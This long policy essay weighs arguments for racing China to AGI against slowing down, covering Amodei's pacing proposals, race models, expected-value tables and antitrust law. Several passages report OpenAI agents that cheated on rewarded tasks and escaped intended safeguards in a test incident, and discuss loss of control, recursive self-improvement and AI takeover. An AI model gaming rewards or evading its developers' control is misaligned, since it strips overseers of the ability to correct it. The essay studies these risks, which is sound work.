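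The incident can support either side. The agents got in one another's way and did little lasting damage, and people regained control once they understood what was going on. OpenAI isolated the model responsible and delayed its largest training runs. It had been testing the agents with fewer safeguards than it uses for its products. On the other hand, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". People regained control only because the agents were not capable enough to prevent it, and Amodei expects that to change quickly.

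It also weakens a common answer to worries about control, which is that a developer can build a dangerous model, study it in isolation and then decide whether to release it. OpenAI was only testing this model, behind barriers it believed would hold.

Amodei's other reason was recursive self-improvement. In January he thought AI might be one or two years from building its successors without human help. By September he thought the process had begun. When AI does more of the research, people check a smaller share of the steps, and a fault in one model can reach the next in more ways. At OpenAI, training had already made models cheat more often before anyone understood how far the cheating would go.

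### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and head of the Future of Life Institute, criticized the entente plan in October 2024, the month Amodei published it. In *The Hopium Wars* he distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively once either finishes. He thinks a race to AGI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West scales up quickly, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

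Tegmark does not think existing safety work will be ready in time. He says most of it trains models not to say bad things, when it should train them not to have bad goals. He compares the current approach to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and he doesn't accept trade secrecy as a reason for a company to withhold one. He argues that a company that lost the race would still much prefer a winner that controlled its AI to a world run by machines, so it has every reason to share its plan. This argument is good for pure safety methods but weaker for methods that also make a model more capable, because publishing those speeds up the rival.

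Tegmark notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that AI smarter than people could take over. They predict, however, that they will not lose control of it. So they and Tegmark disagree mostly about how likely loss of control is. If Tegmark's estimate is right, premises 1 to 3 do not matter, because a win for the democracies would be followed by what he calls an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother.

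His alternative is to develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, at full speed and to hold back AGI until its makers can prove it safe. Regulators already demand such proof in other industries. He writes that a jet engine's failure rate must be below 0.0001% per hour. He expects each country to adopt similar standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries have for medicines.

Readers on the forum LessWrong found this part less convincing. One objected that if tool AI is controllable by definition, advice to build only tool AI amounts to advice to build AI safely. Another asked what would happen to o1, then OpenAI's newest model, for which nobody could offer a numerical guarantee. Nobody can offer one for the models of 2026 either, so requiring one would stop frontier development until somebody worked out how to provide it.

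A more basic disagreement came up in the same discussion. One reader guessed that Amodei saw perhaps a 5–25% chance of an AI disaster but a 50–75% chance of lasting authoritarianism if nobody acts to prevent it. If so, that would explain much of the disagreement. Tegmark replied that even someone with those fears would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. In his view, the United States and China should both keep improving AI they can control and continue to deter each other as they do now. That works only if China also holds back from building AGI, or if controllable AI is enough to deter a country that builds it.

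Another reader pointed out that AI can serve a dictator forever only if people keep control of it. Someone may therefore think lasting authoritarianism is unlikely only because they expect AI to take over first. Tegmark and Amodei could agree completely about what dictators would do with AI and still reach opposite conclusions.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a more careful version of the charge that doesn't depend on control being nearly impossible. They wrote just after a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. They grant the assumptions behind such a race and ask what else follows from them.

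The main assumption is a strong form of premise 2, that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a superintelligence that escaped control could defeat every country's army, including that of the country that built it. Believing this form of premise 2 therefore means believing that loss of control would be a catastrophe.

Katzke and Futerman think that the conditions for a decisive lead also make loss of control more likely. A lead can be decisive only if rivals can't catch up or interfere in time, so AI would probably have to improve extremely fast. Control is hardest during such rapid improvement, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a vastly stronger one, and researchers would have very little time to invent new ones. Competition makes this worse by drawing money and people away from work on control.

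They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, so they cannot show that the risk is too high to accept. But their argument does stop supporters from relying on two different pictures of AI at once. Premise 4 is plausible if models improve step by step and developers correct each one before building the next, whereas premise 2 is plausible if AI improves explosively and leaves every rival behind. Developers' experience of controlling AI comes from models too weak to decide a war, so it is fairly limited evidence about whether they could control a superintelligence powerful enough to decide one.

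A supporter can reply that a lead could become decisive gradually. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this possibility in a footnote, but think rivals would see the result coming and act first. The supporter can instead adopt a weaker version of premise 2, in which AI brings a useful but temporary advantage. This makes control more plausible, but it also means there is less to lose by letting China lead, so there is less reason to take a risk.

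"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it were confident that the other was doing the same. Whether either country could verify the other's restraint is a separate problem.

### Can careful developers lower the risk?

Amodei's main reply is that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks critics wrongly treat the risk as fixed, as if building AI were like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He writes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices.

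The Hugging Face incident is evidence that the risk depends on what developers do, but not that they know what to do. OpenAI set impossible tasks without teaching its agents to give up, rewarded cheating that it hadn't spotted, and reduced its safeguards during the tests. Other choices might have prevented the incident, but OpenAI did not know in June that these were the ones that mattered. Amodei himself rejects the idea that the incident was one company's failure, and says that similar but less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

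They would also have to do it very reliably. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long critique of the January essay, quotes Anthropic's goal for 2026 of training Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave. That would be a fine result for a chatbot, but powerful AI could run as millions of copies. If a million copies each took a thousand actions a day and one action in a million went badly wrong, that would be a thousand bad actions a day. Most would be harmless by themselves, as were most of the messages on the agents' board.

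Amodei's second reply is that a careful leader makes everyone safer. Other companies can copy its methods, and its AI can help defend against AI that someone else has built carelessly. This defence works only if the leader can control its own AI, so it can't be evidence for premise 4. As Amodei admitted in January, companies train their models in similar ways, so the defending AI might fail for the same reasons as the AI it is meant to stop. Rendall and his co-authors add that the least cautious developer can determine the outcome for everyone, because developers who want to act responsibly will still disagree about what is safe. A careful leader would need a way to hold the others back, or enough time to prepare for what they build.

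The third reply is premise 1, that abstaining leaves the work to others. If that is right, a single company that takes part adds little to the danger, but it also adds little safety unless it is much more careful than the company that would have taken its place or changes how the rest behave. The reply is weaker when the US government makes it, because the government could restrain every American developer at once and might slow Chinese ones too.

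Some researchers also argue that nobody can learn to control powerful AI without building something close to it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this argument, though it opposes racing. The argument is that stronger models give safety researchers something realistic to study and may eventually do much of the research themselves, so slowing AI would slow safety work too. OpenAI planned to build an automated safety researcher, but it disbanded the team responsible in 2024, reportedly without ever giving the team the 20% of computing power the company had promised.

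Amodei partly agrees. He says that slowing down in 2023 to work on these problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and thinks that taking another year or two to study them before building stronger ones could greatly reduce the risk.

Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, who thinks that Anthropic has quietly reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said that it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario, where AI is very hard to make safe, unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". Such evidence arrived within months, and to his credit he changed his mind. But the evidence was an attack on another company, and with more capable agents the first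 convincing evidence might come too late to use. The same problem affects his promise to stop if Anthropic ever comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, because a company that waits for proof of danger will stop later, if at all, than one that needs proof of safety to continue.

### How much risk the argument can bear

A simple calculation shows when the warnings and the China argument fit together. Score a world in which a democracy leads and keeps control of its AI as 1, a world in which an authoritarian state does so as *v*, and loss of control as 0. Let *p* be the chance that somebody loses control, and *w* the chance that a democracy leads if nobody does. The expected value of a policy is then

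(1 − *p*) × [*w* + (1 − *w*) × *v*].

All four premises affect this value. Under premise 4, *p* is small, and under premise 3, *v* is well below 1. Premise 2 affects *v* because an authoritarian leader that gains little power can do little harm, which keeps *v* close to 1. Under premise 1, if democracies hold back, *w* will fall a lot and *p* will not.

The numbers that follow are only illustrative. Suppose that democracies have a 90% chance of leading if they build and 30% if they hold back. Suppose also that holding back still leaves a 10% risk of losing control, because others continue. If *v* is 0.3, holding back is worth

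0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.459.

Building is worth (1 − *p*) × 0.93, so it is the better choice as long as its own risk, *p*, is below about 51%. If an authoritarian lead would be bad but tolerable, with *v* at 0.8, the limit drops to about 21%.

Now suppose that holding back leads to an agreement with China, which leaves democracies a 70% chance of leading. Building then has a smaller advantage, and the limits are lower again.

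| Highest risk of losing control at which building is still better | Authoritarian lead scores 0.3 | Authoritarian lead scores 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back, no agreement | 51% | 21% |
| Holding back, with an agreement | 24% | 14% |

A developer that fears an authoritarian lead enough can therefore announce a 40% chance of catastrophe and keep building without contradicting itself, though that may be alarming. For a developer that thinks an agreement is possible and an authoritarian lead tolerable, building becomes the worse choice before it adds four percentage points of risk, since 10% of the risk remains even if the developer doesn't build.

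Nobody can measure *p*, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15% as the risk of catastrophe in a race. That figure is based on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. A 15% risk would be acceptable in three of the four cases in the table. But the paper assumes that a pause brings maximum safety. If holding back removed the whole risk instead of leaving 10%, the highest acceptable risk for *v* = 0.8 would be about 12% even without an agreement, so 15% would be too high. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be if democracies held back, which depends on what China would do.

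The calculation uses the same value of *p* whoever leads, although Anthropic believes Chinese developers are less careful. Suppose an authoritarian leader has a 20% chance of losing control, while a democracy that leads after holding back has a 10% chance. With *v* = 0.8 and no agreement, building would then be the better choice for a democracy up to a risk of losing control of about 27%. This difference in risk strengthens the China argument somewhat.

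### Worse outcomes and repeated risks

Scoring every loss of control as 0 ignores differences in severity. People might recover from a mild loss of control, but a severe one might be worse than extinction, for example if AI kept people alive in permanent misery. If loss of control scores −1 instead of 0, the 21% limit falls to about 15%. As the score falls further, the limit approaches 10%, the risk that exists even if democracies hold back. Someone who regards loss of control as incomparably bad should therefore accept building only if it adds no risk.

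Lasting tyranny might also be worse than extinction. If *v* is −0.5 and loss of control stays at 0, holding back has a negative expected value in the example, so building is better no matter how likely it is to end in disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control for similar reasons.

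The physicist Arthur Compton held the opposite view. Before the first atomic test, scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Compton later said it would have been better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman call this an extreme position. In its favour, people have overthrown many tyrannies, but extinction is permanent. That point loses most of its force if AI could make a tyranny permanent too, so the China argument relies on that claim more heavily than its supporters usually admit.

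The leader in AI would also have to keep control for as long as it kept building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that disaster could happen at many stages, including long after the first AGI. A developer with a 5% chance of losing control of each new generation of AI would have a 23% chance of losing control at least once in five generations. Rendall and colleagues also worry that early success would make people complacent, as they believe decades without nuclear war have done.

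### Who may take the risk

An expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. The US government considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control, so it builds and cuts its chance of disaster from 20% to 10%. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the American decision to build raises humanity's risk of losing control from 2% to 10%, making everyone else less safe even though the United States is safer by its government's standards.

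Few people have agreed to that. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Tegmark thinks all of humanity should have a say in its own destiny, and finds it hypocritical to rush to AGI in the name of democracy while ignoring what people want. One reader of his essay replied that a global vote in the 17th century might have stopped the industrial revolution, and that this might not have been right either. That is a fair point about ordinary progress, where people can correct mistakes as they go, but it is less persuasive for a decision that might leave nobody able to correct mistakes.

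Polls about safety don't settle the matter, because pollsters seldom ask what people would accept to keep China from leading. Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slowing down would give society time for a proper debate. But voters in the United States are a small share of the people who bear the risk. A farmer in Kenya may expect to live about as well under Chinese leadership as under American. For her *v* is close to 1, and the limit in the example is 10%, so building would be in her interest only if it added no risk.

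## A lead used as time for safety work

As a middle course between building and holding back, a country that is well ahead can build more slowly and use part of its lead for safety work. On this view, a developer can fear losing control of AI and still want to stay ahead of China, because only a lead would give it time to be careful. This is the main attempt to reconcile that fear with the argument for building first. It works only if the lead is long enough for the safety work and the leader actually slows down.

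### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a five-part mathematical model of such a race a decade before the companies began to warn about one.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
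4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When *μ* is large, teams differ so much in skill that lowering safety levels rarely changes who wins. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

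Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

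*s* = Δ / *e*,

or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead cuts that to 60%, and so does halving the enmity.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to *μ* = 2, where the largest possible difference in skill is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

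| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the risk, whatever the teams know. Adding teams usually increases it, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

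### Whose lead, and over whom

Anthropic's *2028* paper warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would skip precautions and governments would delay regulation. The formula Δ/*e* supports this if each side knows roughly how capable the other is. But when teams know only their own capability, the size of the gap does not affect how careful they are.

The model gives less support to the idea that the lead over China is the one that matters. Δ is the lead over the second-best team, and Anthropic's closest rival is OpenAI. If OpenAI is a month behind, Anthropic can't be much more cautious without risking its lead, even if China is a year behind. American companies can use their lead over China for safety work only if they slow down together, and so behave more like one team.

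Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in their derivation the follower decides whether to gamble. How careful an American leader can be therefore also depends on how much Chinese developers would mind an American win. Chip controls lengthen the lead but may increase this enmity. If they doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader could be no more careful than before.

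There are signs of this. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, whose reasoning and distrust AI developers in San Francisco would recognize. Liu writes that slacking off would achieve nothing, since other companies would build the same models anyway, so he has no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

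The model ends when one team wins, so it leaves out any second team that goes on to run the same risk a year later. It also assumes that the leader converts its whole advantage into safety, because winning by a wide margin is worth no more in the model than winning narrowly, whereas a real company gets customers and investors from a wide margin.

### The September proposal

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out a three-step plan in September.

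1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some of this would need government support to be legal.
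3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The steps need not come strictly in that order. The second step uses up the lead, and Amodei set a limit on it. According to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei wrote that the slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If democracies slow down by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects that are not pacing themselves will pull ahead. He warned that those projects would run the misalignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they got through safely, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Shultz disputes the words "carefully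 preventing", since OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models.

The limit makes a longer lead more valuable, so the essay also calls for measures to lengthen it. It says Washington should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and repeats Anthropic's May requests for action against smuggling, distillation and the use of data centres abroad. It also calls for better security at the AI companies.

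According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Amodei thinks these measures would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years, when he expects AI to matter most geopolitically. In that article Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, calls it contradictory to say that pacing requires cooperation with China while trying to hold China back. The two are compatible in Amodei's plan, because the restrictions would let democracies slow down by themselves. Xiang's objection is much stronger against the last step of the plan, which involves cooperation with China.

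The plan relies on a lead that widens over three to five years, but in the same essay Amodei worried that a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The wider lead would come too late to allow a slowdown in those months, so democracies would have to slow down using roughly the lead they already have.

### What Anthropic did in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined American legislation for the second step. Amodei asked for compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace the frontier as a whole. Those powers would let the government block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

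Under the speed limit, a company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next and people neither intervene nor understand what is happening. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

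Anthropic took two steps of its own, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for such research. It also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Dario Amodei's second *Pacing the Frontier* essay deals with China only briefly. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backs three export control bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz agrees with all of this, though he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate for superintelligence.

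### How much of the lead caution would use

Epoch AI's average for the American lead was seven months. The cost of caution depends on which kind of caution one has in mind.

In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the safety rules then under discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. He compared this with a tenfold American advantage in compute. If the rules used up 2% of American compute, the advantage would fall from 10 to 9.8 times. Algorithmic progress of three- to sixfold a year, the range in Epoch AI's and Barnett's figures, would make up that loss in four to seven days. Taking 1–2% directly off a seven-month lead would shorten it by two to four days.

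The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the new measures. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that Anthropic's delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues.

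A waiting period would have a larger effect. The group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay AI that can do all AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by two weeks and four weeks, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

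The table compares these delays with a seven-month lead, on the assumption that the whole American industry adopts each measure and China does not slow down.

| Measure | Delay | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules proposed by 2025 | 2–4 days | 1–2% |
| A six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days | About 1% |
| A 14-day wait | 2–5 weeks | 7–17% |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | 2–5 months | 29–71% |
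| The "extra year or two" Amodei wants | 12–24 months | 170–340% |

Alexander's figure is a good answer to the claim that testing and reporting rules would let China win the race. But it isn't evidence that pacing would have little effect on the lead, because he was estimating the effect of much milder rules. The waiting period Amodei proposes for the law would fit within the present lead, though it could use up most of it. The year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk is longer than the lead.

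A one-year slowdown would fit within the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped in May to secure through tighter controls. It would use up half of a 24-month lead and all of a 12-month one. The plan is therefore consistent in theory, but it depends on a lead that the United States does not yet have.

Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. His group thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any plausible American lead. It would pause AI research now and try hard to negotiate with China. If China insisted on racing, the group thinks the United States should develop AI "as slowly as possible without losing to China". That fallback is close to Amodei's rule, so the two sides disagree more about whether to rely on a lead than about how to use one.

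### Counting the lead in chips

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the few months by which American models are ahead matter less than the US compute advantage of about nine to one. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean limiting AI research, for example by capping the compute that laboratories may use for it, while everyone continues to use existing AI.

He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. The American laboratory could then match the Chinese laboratory's research using less than a third of its own compute. It could also use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory and still have more than 40% of its own left for safety, security and customers.

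The United States could also run many more copies of its models than China. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half for research. If the United States has nine units and also uses half a unit for research, it has 8.5 left for other uses, 17 times China's 0.5. That assumes the American companies share a single research effort. If four companies each used half a unit, the ratio would still be 14 to one.

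Parrack adds that going fast also causes problems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. If a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, it might slow development little or not at all. He also wants companies to use the time to improve their security, because a lead is of little use if spies can quickly copy the technology.

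His argument depends on a weak form of premise 2. Nine times the compute is a large safety margin if AI brings power mainly through the number of copies at work in offices, factories and armies, but the number of weaker models the other side can run hardly matters if the first superintelligence can disable its rivals within weeks. The argument also depends on export controls, which currently allow China to buy large numbers of American chips.

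A cap on research compute has a practical advantage over a limit on the size of training runs, because it would also cover the experiments that lead to new models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took relatively little compute to train, so a limit on training runs might not have slowed the company at all. The AI Futures Project prefers research caps to Amodei's proposal to block models case by case.

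### Slowing down as a gift to China

Opponents of the plan doubt that democracies can do any of this without losing the AI race. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says the race can be won by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both routes. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Amodei wants a model's owner to be able to withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

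Leavy is right that strict rules would make it harder for American companies to compete with free Chinese models, and Amodei's plan offers little to offset this. Leavy's second point assumes premise 4, that whoever reaches superintelligence first will control it. Amodei wants to slow down because he doubts that premise.

Amodei used to accept much of Leavy's argument. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down with safety laws, and he looked for a way to have such laws and stay ahead. Two replies have become available since. The first is that if Chinese laboratories build partly on American models, a slower American frontier slows them too, as *America First* suggests, though nobody knows by how much. The second is the rule that democracies may slow down only by as much as their lead. A country that follows this rule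 never falls behind, provided it knows how large its lead is.

### A lead that nobody can measure

Epoch AI's estimates of the American lead since 2023 range from four to 14 months. If the United States assumed the seven-month average but its lead was actually four months, a five-month slowdown would put China ahead, and the US government might not find out until a Chinese company released a better model. Bauschard points out that an American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company might release a better one in October.

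Embedded evaluators could establish how good the unreleased American models are. Nobody has similar access to Chinese laboratories, so the Chinese side of the comparison would remain a guess. A cautious government could assume a lead of four months, the low end of the range, but a 60- to 90-day wait might then use up all of it.

Better measurement would also carry a risk, because in the model the chance of disaster rises when everyone knows how close the race is. A published estimate that China was only two months behind would give Chinese developers a reason to take more risks and American developers a reason to stop delaying for safety work. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy, for its part, makes it harder for rivals to build trust. Parrack's approach avoids part of the difficulty, since governments can estimate a country's stock of chips more easily than the quality of models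 it keeps secret.

### Do leaders spend their leads?

The leader in a race can usually find a new reason to keep going after learning that it is far ahead. Fear of a German atomic bomb was the main reason for the Manhattan Project. In late 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from building one, but the project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, while most of his colleagues stayed. The war with Japan gave them another reason to finish.

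Anthropic provides counterexamples on a smaller scale. It had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission. The 2022 delay shows that a company can give up a lead, but that doing so alone achieves little.

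Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should set its own pace. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint. Karpf argues that even if Amodei is sincere, the same few companies should not have the power to police themselves.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic is sacrificing too little. After the September essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 when he should stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, and a 14-day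 wait for each would add up to 84 days.

In Anthropic's defense, it called the wait a small first step, and Lifland finds even the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful as practice. A company that waited 90 days alone would mostly lose ground to OpenAI. But this means Anthropic can't use America's lead over China by itself. It can use only its own much shorter lead over its American competitors, so most of the safety benefit depends on a law or an agreement that covers all the American companies.

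### Antitrust law

An agreement among competitors to slow down may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products resembles what a cartel does. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that companies and professions may not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

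Days after the September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they built the complaint from public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The alleged harm is that paying subscribers would get worse models than they otherwise would have, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Scripps News, 2026). Public support for the same idea does not prove an agreement, but the case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown with one another.

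In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill. The Trump administration has been hostile to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out new competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

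The suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products could also use the agreement to protect their profits, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. But the companies may not need a broad exemption from antitrust law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Sharing test methods or incident reports is fairly easy to defend. An agreement on how fast models may improve is the hardest to defend, and it is the kind that would use the lead as time for safety work.

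Legislation avoids the problem because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. The waiting period in Part 2 would need no exemption if Congress imposed it, and it would also bind companies that would not join a voluntary agreement. But Congress would have to decide how much of the lead over China to give up without knowing how large the lead is.

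## Agreement with China while competing with it

The United States could spend longer on safety without losing its lead if China slowed down too. Altman left this possibility out in 2024, when he wrote that there was no third option besides democratic and authoritarian AI. Amodei considered it in January 2026 but saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop or to enforce an agreement with them, so his entente strategy relies on superiority over them. Both positions become weaker as an agreement becomes more likely.

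### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

One situation in which rivals may fail to cooperate is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did, and neither can believe the other's promise to hold back.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag, so he leaves only if he expects the others to leave. In a race of this kind, each side wants to hold back if the other does, and the only obstacle is distrust.

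The risk of losing control can turn the first game into the second. Suppose, for illustration, that a country scores 1 if it leads and keeps control of its AI, 0.3 if its rival does, and 0 if anyone loses control. If both hold back, each scores 0.8, because they give up some of AI's benefits. If both race, each has an even chance of leading, but the risk of losing control is higher because both skip precautions.

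| What the two countries do | Score at low risk (5% if one races, 10% if both do) | Score at high risk (30% if one races, 40% if both do) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| This country races alone | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Both race | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| The rival races alone | 0.29 | 0.21 |

At low risk, a country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (0.95 against 0.80) or races (0.59 against 0.29). At high risk, racing is still better if the rival races, but holding back is better if the rival holds back. The switch happens when a country racing alone would have more than a 20% chance of losing control, because racing alone is then worth less than the 0.80 it would get by agreement.

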